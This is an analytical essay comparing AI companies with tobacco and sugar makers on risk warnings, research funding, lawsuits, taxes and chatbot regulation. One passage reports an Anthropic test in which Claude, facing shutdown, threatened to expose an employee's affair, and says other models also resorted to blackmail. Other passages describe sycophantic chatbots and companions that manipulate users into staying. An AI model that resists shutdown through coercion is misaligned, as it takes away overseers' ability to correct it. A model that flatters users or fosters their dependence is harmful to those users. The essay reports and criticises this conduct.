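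People who believe a warning tend to give it before they have anything to sell, and to keep giving it when doing so is against their interests. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on how AI systems could go wrong. In June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he proposed having outside auditors test new models and letting governments block dangerous ones, rules that would also apply to Anthropic.

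Anthropic's spending on this is weaker evidence. Rogelberg (2026) reported that the company gave $20 million to a political group that favours regulation. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reported that it also announced $200 million for research on AI's effects on society. Together, these sums are a little over 2% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a finished model for months because of a test result, and losing customers to a competitor that didn't wait.

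Warnings from people who have left the industry are harder to dismiss as advertising. In 2026 Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, quit the industry and warned of major risks within a year or two. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS NewsHour that the warning got so much attention because Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". Former employees may still own shares, but few would predict human extinction to raise the share price.

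Some people in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the dangers to help Anthropic's reputation and sales, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He replied that people can already check some of what he says, and that the rest depends on the future. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Darren Jones, a British politician who wants a treaty on superintelligence, noted claims of "marketing hype" in the debate before AI companies sell shares to the public.

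It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies' warnings are partly promotion. Telling employers that AI could do half of all entry-level office work also gives them a reason to buy it, whereas saying that a cigarette may kill the smoker does nothing to sell cigarettes. If promotion were the main motive, companies would talk most about risks that make their models sound capable, such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment, and least about those that make them sound defective, such as flattery and wrong answers. They would also warn most when it helped sales. The record on timing is mixed. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026, when, by his own account, politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks. In the essay he also criticised people who had warned about AI in sensational language without evidence, which would be odd if he wanted only a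 dramatic effect.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI executives distract from present harm by talking about future threats, whereas the executives at the Plaza Hotel asked for more research into present harm. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing new language models while EU politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law to deal with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed paused anything. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had written. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the companies noticed that talking about future threats worked than that they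 planned it in a secret meeting.

Musk's behaviour fits this account well, because he registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Other facts fit less well. Altman and Amodei did not sign the March letter, and the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, covers present uses such as software that screens job applicants.

The distraction theory also predicts that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, which they still considered more pressing. Legislators have less time than survey respondents and might be easier to distract. A company using talk of catastrophe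 to argue against a particular rule on present harm would be good evidence of distraction.

Tobacco companies' internal documents contradicted their public statements, which showed that the companies were insincere. The few private messages from AI companies that have become public so far mostly match the companies' public warnings. In a 2015 email to Musk that a lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought not, and concluded that someone other than Google should develop it first.

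### Building what they warn about

Altman's email also contains the reasoning that critics find hardest to accept. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* accuses Anthropic of listing the grim things its products might do and then continuing to develop those products. It cites a report in which Anthropic said the world should slow AI development "if it were possible", but suggested that the company would have to keep going while less careful companies did.

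A cigarette maker could have made the same argument. If Philip Morris had closed in 1964, most Marlboro smokers would have bought Camels, but few people would have accepted that as an excuse for selling Marlboros. Anthropic's version is somewhat better, because the company believes that a careful developer can make the technology safer and influence the others, whereas nobody knew how to make a safe cigarette. But the argument is also convenient, because a company that accepts it can do what it would do if it cared only about money, and the company itself judges whether it is careful.

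Anyone who believes that only a general slowdown would help should want laws that bind everyone. Amodei asks for such laws. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI may have changed its mind honestly, but by 2025 it also had much more to lose from a delay.

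In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on AI safety. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) cites New Yorker reporting that the team got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI has since dissolved the team. The pledge resembles the research pledge in the Frank Statement, except that OpenAI's team was trying to solve the problem, while the tobacco committee was trying to obscure it.

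### What users hear and what legislators hear

Warnings about catastrophe don't help people decide how much time to spend talking to a chatbot. If an AI system helps a terrorist make a virus, the victims will include people who never used one, and a user who spends less time on a chatbot does nothing to prevent the attack. In the terms used earlier, catastrophe is an externality, while dependence is mostly an internality. Speaking frankly about catastrophe therefore doesn't replace warning users about dependence, just as a car maker that speaks frankly about climate change still has to tell its customers about faulty brakes.

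Legislators have heard a great deal about the harm AI could do to society. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told senators that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He also reassured them about harm to users, saying that OpenAI tried not to design for engagement, did not depend on advertising, and was so short of chips that it would be better off if people used its products less. These assurances were believable while ChatGPT earned its money from subscriptions. Within three years, OpenAI had set a target of 5% more daily users and started selling ads.

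ChatGPT users see a line below the chat box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Character.AI tells people that its characters are not real and that they should treat what the characters say as fiction. Both warnings are about accuracy, and neither covers the risk that people may find it hard to stop using the product. OpenAI has discussed that risk, but mostly where few users would look. In August 2024 it said in a long technical document on GPT-4o that people might form social relationships with the model and need less contact with other people. It later published estimates of how many users seem too attached. The nearest thing to a warning in the app is a reminder to take a break.

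Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, thinks OpenAI should have written to everyone who used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and told them which messages came from it. American regulators made Flo, a period-tracking app, notify its users directly after it had shared their data. The idea seems cheap, and it seems sensible because a woman who had asked that version of ChatGPT whether to leave her job would have had good reason to ask again.

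Meyer also argues that, as with tobacco, the important question is what the companies knew and when. The comparison partly holds for sycophancy, because OpenAI released the April 2025 version despite its testers' doubts. But the company admitted this about a week later, whereas Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer called nicotine addictive 31 years before his company's head denied it to Congress. Meyer's other evidence is weaker. She quotes Altman as saying a model that never said anything it wasn't sure of would lose the "magic" people like, but that remark is about factual errors, not flattery.

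When companies face addiction claims in court, they can sound much more like cigarette makers. In a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts testified that the evidence was too weak to blame those products, according to Kayser-Bril. The trial concerned social media, but Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also make two of the most widely used AI assistants. Either company could therefore call for more research on compulsive use while its own researchers warn about superintelligence.

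The evidence on dependence is still too thin to justify a warning as blunt as those on cigarette packets. But a company could show each user how many hours they spent on its product last month and how that compares with other users, and add that some heavy users find it difficult to cut down. This would cost a company without advertising little, unless subscribers who cut down also cancelled.

### Who pays for research, and who has the data

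*The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They were able to determine the funding of 83 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and 48 of the 83 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. The paper asks readers to imagine a health-policy conference where tobacco companies had funded the event and many of the speakers.

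The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because most computer scientists try to make software work better. A professor who takes Google's money to design a faster algorithm isn't judging whether Google's products hurt anyone. The conflict of interest matters much more for the smaller number who study harm.

Funding can bias research without making any researcher dishonest. Suppose ten researchers study a product. Five use methods that tend to find harm, five use methods that tend not to, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds the second group, whose members can now hire assistants and publish three papers a year each. Fifteen of the 20 papers published each year now use methods that tend not to find harm, although nobody has changed their methods or their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025)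 calls this "industrial selection". The sugar foundation's choice of Harvard reviewers looks like an example.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe research that shifts the blame to users. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, and Facebook employees published a study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm. Such findings can be true and still mislead people about what matters most.

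Standards of proof can vary too. In one study of Facebook's benefits, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, found that leaving the platform was associated with 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a result that large 1.5% of the time, but a correction for the number of effects tested raised this to 7.6%. That was above the usual 5% limit, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. The correction was good practice, but the company's research on benefits had used a looser rule.

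Most of these examples come from social media, but outside researchers have just as much trouble getting data on chatbots. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track what spread on Facebook, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Chatbot conversations were private from the start, so outsiders never had anything like CrowdTangle. Even the best-known study of ChatGPT and loneliness needed OpenAI's cooperation.

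Calls for more evidence are difficult to judge. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that they have often served to delay regulation. It compares a 2024 letter from members of Congress, who opposed a California AI safety bill because they considered the risks it addressed hypothetical, with 1965 testimony from a doctor who wanted no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article asking for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

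The two demands for evidence look alike, but today's is more reasonable, at least from people who also want companies to hand over the data. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reviewed the research and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has published a comparable review of chatbots, because the studies don't exist yet. The demand is much less reasonable from a company that has the data and doesn't share it. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that make companies disclose more, which even sceptics of regulation could accept.

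### Unfavourable findings that AI companies published

AI companies have published results that make them look bad. Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company and let it discover that it was about to be shut down. Claude threatened to expose an employee's affair unless he stopped the shutdown. Anthropic published this result itself, as Rogelberg (2025) noted, and said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies had also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has also reported that hackers it believed were backed by China used Claude for spying. OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic update and, with MIT, the study that linked longer use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence.

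Tobacco companies published nothing comparable about their own products in the 1950s and 1960s, which counts against the idea that AI companies are simply copying them. But cigarette makers' worst findings were about ordinary customers using the product normally, while most of what AI companies disclose is about extreme tests or criminals. Reporting that a model attempted blackmail also makes it sound capable enough to be worth buying. The joint study with MIT is the more impressive disclosure because it reflects badly on everyday use and doesn't make the product sound more powerful.

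Outsiders also can't tell what the companies have left out. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues. Meta's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers became public only when an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it. OpenAI did not volunteer that users had been more likely to return to the flattering version of GPT-4o; employees told the New York Times.

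Independent testing helps with some risks more than others. The Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the government said the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can repeat a test of whether it resorts to blackmail, or check how often it flatters people. They can't find out whether its heaviest users have tried to cut down and failed, because that requires following the same people for months, and only the company has the records to do that at scale.

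## How taxes, lawsuits and laws change the incentive

A company that profits from heavy use has little reason to discourage it unless that use also costs the company money. A tax raises the cost of each pack of cigarettes or hour of use, and the threat of lawsuits adds an expected cost for harming people. A design rule bans some versions of the product even if they are profitable.

### Adding taxes and lawsuits to the formula

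Let t be a tax on each hour of chatbot use, and L the legal costs a company expects per user each month. The lifetime value of a user becomes:

(S + (a − c − t)h − L) / (1 − r)

A design rule limits the hours, h, or bans a feature that the company was using to raise retention, r, so it doesn't need its own term.

In the earlier example, a more absorbing chatbot doubled a subscriber's use and raised the subscriber's value to the company from $180 to $229. A tax of about 13 cents per hour of use would cancel that gain, because the subscriber would then be worth about $154 with either version. That tax would be larger than the cost of computing, which is 10 cents an hour. A free user whose advertisements earn 15 cents an hour brings in 5 cents after computing costs, so a tax of 5 cents an hour would remove all the profit.

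Lawsuits can have the same effect. With a million subscribers, the more absorbing chatbot is worth an extra $49 million. If it also led to nine more successful lawsuits at $6 million each, they would cost the company $54 million, and it would do better to keep the old version. But many people who are harmed never sue, and others sue and lose. If only one in ten wins compensation, the company pays for about a tenth of the harm.

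### Cigarette taxes and the 1998 settlement

The International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 2011 that when the price of cigarettes rises by 10% in a rich country, people buy about 4% fewer. Some smokers quit, some smoke less and some teenagers never start. Economists often justify cigarette taxes by the harm smokers do to other people, but Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi calculated in 2001 that the harm smokers do to themselves without fully taking it into account (the "internality") would alone justify a tax of at least $1 a pack.

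Cigarette makers usually pass a tax on to smokers, so the tax reduces smoking without much changing what the makers earn on each pack they sell. If a tax reduced Altria's sales by 5%, the company would still make about $2.80 on every remaining pack and would still want its customers to keep smoking.

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the 46 states that had not already settled. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising with cartoons and on billboards, and to close the research council that had grown out of the Frank Statement.

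The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so they work much like a tax. The companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack and sold about a tenth fewer cigarettes in 1999 than in 1998. The share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.5% in 1997 to 24.4% in 2003, though higher state taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also helped. But several states sold bonds backed by future settlement payments, so a rapid fall in smoking became a financial problem for them or their investors.

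The companies also had to publish internal documents they had handed over in the lawsuits. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, which researchers have used to study how the companies designed cigarettes and, later, children's drinks. A company that expects its internal documents to become public has a reason to behave better, or to put less in writing.

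### Sugar taxes and new recipes

Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre on sugary drinks in 2014, which raised prices by about 10%. Colchero and colleagues (2016) found that Mexicans bought 6% less of these drinks in the first year than expected from earlier trends. Philadelphia's tax of 1.5 cents an ounce, which began in 2017, was much higher. Roberto and colleagues (2019) found that sales of taxed drinks at large shops in the city fell by 51%, or by 38% after accounting for people who bought them outside the city instead.

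Britain taxed the sugar more directly. From April 2018, manufacturers paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams, and nothing on the rest. Companies could avoid the tax by changing their recipes, and the government had given two years' notice. By February 2019, only about 15% of soft drinks were above the lower threshold, compared with the 49% that Scarborough and colleagues (2020) expected without the tax. A year after the tax began, households were buying as much soft drink as before but getting about 10% less sugar from it, according to Pell and colleagues (2021).

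The British tax is the more promising model for chatbots because it made only the harmful ingredient expensive and did not limit how much companies could sell. But it depended on that ingredient being easy to measure.

### What the juries decided about Meta and YouTube

Social media companies have faced lawsuits modelled partly on those against tobacco companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

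The jurors decided that the two companies had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. The jurors had to ignore the posts and videos KGM saw, because a US law known as Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers instead blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

KGM only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems. The jury did not decide that social media was the main cause, or that it is addictive for most people. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said no therapist had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for about a minute a day on average, which makes its share of the blame look harder to justify than Meta's. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict,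 according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misleading the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people. In August, a judge in the same case ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a claim states have more often used against polluters. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit teenagers' monthly use, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. His five-year order also requires Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children in the state. Meta denied the claims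 and said it would appeal.

These sums are small relative to Meta's profits. Meta made about $60 billion in 2025, so its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals about 37 minutes of profit. The two New Mexico judgments together equal less than six days of profit, and investors seemed unconcerned by them, according to KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The verdicts matter more as a guide to what the thousands of similar lawsuits might cost.

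### Meta's settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of trying to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young users, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). Four of them went to trial in August 2026. About a week later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

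A settlement requires Meta to limit how long teenagers spend on Facebook and Instagram each day and restrict their access late at night. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and meet a required accuracy in telling children, teenagers and adults apart. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that the agreement does not restrict endless scrolling. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

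About $5 billion of the money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar limits and payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits on teenagers. These terms address the risk that teenagers will switch to a competitor if only one company limits their use. They also give the states a reason to pursue the competitors.

The guaranteed $12 billion is about ten weeks of Meta's 2025 profit. Unlike the tobacco payments, it doesn't grow when people use the product more, so it doesn't make an extra hour on Instagram less profitable. The time limits do more to change the incentive, at least for teenagers, because Meta can't sell advertising to reach them when they aren't using its apps.

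The public will probably also learn less from the settlement than it did from the tobacco agreement. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta also avoided about two more months of testimony by settling early.

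### Families' lawsuits against AI companies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Brookings' *Why AI companies need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) states as fact that a chatbot persuaded him to kill himself. No jury decided whether that was true, because Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and those of several other families.

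Two months earlier, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. This may be the clearest case so far of legal pressure changing a chatbot product, although regulators and journalists were also pressing the company.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death suits, according to JCOTS, and more have followed. A California court is handling many of the cases against OpenAI together.

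Plaintiffs suing a chatbot company have some advantages over KGM. They often have a transcript of what the chatbot said. The company's own model wrote those words, so the company can't easily blame another user, and Section 230 is less clearly a defense. But when the suit is over a suicide, the plaintiffs still have to show that the conversation helped cause it. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager a terrible answer, but it can't show whether a better answer would have changed what he did.

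### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

At least eleven states have sued OpenAI since June 2026. Florida was first. According to JCOTS, Florida accuses the company of promoting ChatGPT in ways that lead people to think it has clinical expertise. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long identical passages. Texas also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, Oregon asked for at least $2.035 billion in damages.

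The eight October suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Oregon's justice department likewise alleges that the app's human-like design is "hooking kids into emotional dependence" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). The evidence that ChatGPT's flattery brings people back is fairly good, but OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests that at least some of the flattery was unintended.

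OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and has called for industry-wide rules. It also released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, after many of the events the states describe. Common Sense Media then found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Oregon alleges that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

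Most of these suits rely on consumer protection law, which mainly punishes companies for misleading people. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying about data privacy, in a separate case from the one about young users (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). But a company can reduce this risk by promising less, without changing the product. The eight states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, and they want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). A New Mexico court has already ordered Meta to make design changes.

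### Laws on companion apps and dependence

In 2025, New York passed the first American law specifically on chatbots. It requires companies that run AI companions to take reasonable steps to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's SB 243, passed later that year, requires a similar procedure for companion chatbots, bans sexually explicit conversations with users the company knows are minors, and requires a reminder to minors every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

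An early draft of SB 243 would also have banned rewards given at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed the ban. JCOTS reports that several advocacy groups stopped supporting the bill after changes the industry had asked for. The remaining provisions do more to stop chatbots from mishandling a crisis than to make heavy use less profitable. The break reminder has limited reach because the average Character.AI user spends only about half as long on the app in a day as it takes to trigger one.

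Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, many modelled on California's. Most require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and companies to have a plan for crises. Some also limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors, which more directly addresses the features that keep people coming back. The laws often exempt customer-service bots, video games and smart speakers, and leave enforcement mainly to attorneys general, who have many other consumer laws to enforce.

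China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like chatbots. The draft bars companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts or induce dependence. It requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and it forbids companions from obstructing users who want to go. The rule on leaving would cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. The rule on design goals is limited because a company can arrive at a habit-forming chatbot through A/B tests without making dependence a goal.

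The EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, unless parents consent, and for a ban on the most harmful addictive features. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with addictive design.

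| Measure | Main effect on the incentive |
|---|---|
| Suicide and crisis procedures (New York, California and others) | Make it costly to mishandle a crisis, with little effect on hours |
| Break reminders (California, China's draft) | Reduce hours, if people take the break |
| Limits on unpredictable rewards for minors (some 2026 state laws) | Remove a way to raise retention |
| Ban on obstructing exit (China's draft) | Removes a way to add minutes to each conversation |
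| Minimum age (European Parliament's resolution) | Removes most revenue from younger users |
| Required safety reports (many state laws) | Make harm easier to detect and so raise expected legal costs |

In the US Congress, the GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require break reminders for minors and stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters. Neither had passed when JCOTS reviewed them in August. JCOTS suggests that Virginia require chatbots to provide summaries of time spent, an easy exit, and a default model with limited sycophancy. These requirements would affect the incentive more directly than most of the laws states have passed.

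### Problems with copying the tobacco model

A tax on each hour of chatbot use would treat all hours alike. It would apply to the help the woman in the earlier example got with her tax form as well as to the chat that kept her up too late. Taxing the amount of computing would be worse, since a programmer's coding agent can use far more of it in an afternoon than a lonely teenager's companion uses in a month. Most chatbot users pay a flat fee or nothing, so they wouldn't notice the tax the way smokers notice a cigarette tax. The company would pay it at first, then probably raise subscription prices or cut free access.

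A chatbot tax modelled on Britain's sugar levy would need something to measure in place of grams of sugar. Sycophancy is the best candidate, because researchers can count how often a model sides with users who are clearly in the wrong. But while a laboratory can reliably measure the sugar in a drink, a company could train its model to pass a sycophancy test and still flatter people elsewhere.

There is no agreed safe level of chatbot use. For cigarettes, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in January 2025 to cap nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, far below the usual 10 to 20, a level it judged too low to keep people addicted. In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, the effect on loneliness did not depend on how much they normally used it. This is a good argument against strict time limits for adults, but a weaker one against banning particular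 tricks, such as a chatbot begging its user not to leave, because such a ban doesn't require knowing how much use is safe.

American free-speech law could also limit the regulation of chatbots, while for cigarettes it limits only the regulation of advertising. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. A company could argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage, but the case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

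Rules about design seem legally safer than rules about what a chatbot may say, though the two are hard to separate when the design consists of words. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds for minors but blocked the part about hiding like counts. A year later, in its settlement, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers. So lawsuits can sometimes get companies to accept rules that legislators might not be able to impose.

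Brookings proposes treating AI companions as a public health matter instead of a technology product. It notes that a new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, while a chatbot needs no approval. Under this proposal, governments would ban minors from using AI companions and make companies remove addictive features, just as they keep harmful medical products off the market.

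The proposal rightly puts the burden of testing on the company, which has the data. But drug approval suits products that stay the same after they are approved, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT over a weekend. Many teenagers use ChatGPT as a companion, so an effective ban would also have to cover general assistants, which would take away a homework tutor as well. A narrower rule might work better. It would require companies to test each major update for sycophancy and for manipulative replies when users say goodbye before giving it to minors, and to let outside researchers repeat the tests.

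## Whether users are safer when a chatbot carries no advertising

Selling ads gives a chatbot company one more reason to want heavy use, but a company without ads still has other reasons. The technology columnist Parmy Olson wrote in 2025 that the subscription model behind chatbots was "healthy for our wellbeing" because it led companies to make their products as useful as possible, and she expected ads to undermine that incentive. She is probably right that ads add to the danger, but the evidence that subscriptions are healthy is much weaker.

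### How ads could change the amount of harm

The total harm a chatbot does depends on how many people use it, how long they use it, how much harm an hour does, and how many users are vulnerable, for example because they are very lonely or prone to delusions. Let N be the number of users, h the hours each of them spends in a year, v the share who are vulnerable, d the harm an hour does to a vulnerable person and e the harm it does to anyone else. Total harm is then:

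N × h × [v × d + (1 − v) × e]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a chatbot for 60 hours a year and 5% of them are vulnerable. An hour does $2 of harm to a vulnerable person and 10 cents to anyone else. The average harm is 19.5 cents an hour, or $11.70 a year per user, and the vulnerable 5% suffer about half of the total. If the vulnerable share of users rises from 5% to 6%, total harm rises by about 10%, the same as if everyone used the chatbot for 10% longer.

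Ads probably raise the number of users, because they fund free access. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a chatbot company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. In their model, ads make it profitable to serve some people who would get nothing useful from a company that relied on subscriptions alone. Having more users increases both total harm and total benefit, but doesn't make the chatbot riskier for any one user. People who can't get a chatbot avoid its harms only by also going without its benefits.

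Advertising could increase or decrease the time people spend with a chatbot. Ads annoy people, who may then use the chatbot less, but they also give the company a reason to lengthen use. On ChatGPT, free users who turn ads off get fewer messages a day, so those who accept ads can chat for longer.

Ads can make each hour of use more harmful by steering people towards bad purchases. *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (Barcay, 2025) argues that a model rewarded for ad revenue could also learn manipulative tactics that no engineer designed. For example, it might answer a question about a job interview by talking about clothes, because fashion retailers bring in more advertising than career counsellors. This would require the company to use ad revenue in training, and OpenAI says it optimises answers only for helpfulness. But the mechanism is plausible, since training on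 users' ratings has already produced unintended flattery.

Nobody seems to have measured how ads affect the share of a chatbot's users who are vulnerable. That share could rise, because someone in love with a chatbot will find it much harder to leave when ads appear than someone who uses it for recipes. Most smokers likewise kept buying when Altria raised its prices.

### Sycophancy came before the ads

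A chatbot can flatter users, and users can come to depend on it, even if it carries no ads. OpenAI released its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, more than nine months before it put ads in ChatGPT. Some users of Replika, which sells subscriptions, said they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

This doesn't show that ads are harmless, just as lung cancer in people who have never smoked doesn't show that cigarettes are safe. Ads might make more people dependent, or make a company slower to fix a product it knows is too absorbing. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, at a time when extra hours of free use only cost it money. It might have waited longer if those hours had brought in ad revenue.

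The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that expects to sell ads later has a reason to build a large, habitual audience first. Instagram ran for three years before it showed any ads. OpenAI announced within weeks of the April update that it was hiring Fidji Simo, who, as Olson noted, had built a large advertising business at the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI may already have had advertisers in mind when it set its target of 5% more daily users that autumn. Replika is better evidence because it has depended on paying users for years.

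### When a company gains from harm

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, ask why people spend so much time on posts that seem to make them worse off. In their model, a platform funded by ads can profit from harmful posts if they keep people there longer, but one funded by subscriptions can't, because people will pay less for a product that harms them.

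Suppose a chatbot starts ending its answers with a teasing question, which adds an hour of use a month and leaves each user 60 cents a month worse off. In the earlier example, an hour of use cost 10 cents in computing and earned 15 cents in ads, so an ad-funded company gains 5 cents a month from each user who stays. A subscriber who notices the harm will pay 60 cents a month less, and the extra hour still costs 10 cents. The subscription company would lose 70 cents a month on that subscriber, so it drops the question.

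But a subscription protects the subscriber only from harm she can see. If she believes the teasing question makes the chatbot worth 40 cents more a month, the subscription company can raise its price by 40 cents and gain 30 after paying for the computing, six times what the ad-funded company gains. Several of the experiments described earlier suggest that chatbot users often can't see the harm.

The model also assumes no network effects, meaning that people don't join a platform because others are on it. Chatbots fit this assumption better than social networks do, since most people talk to them alone.

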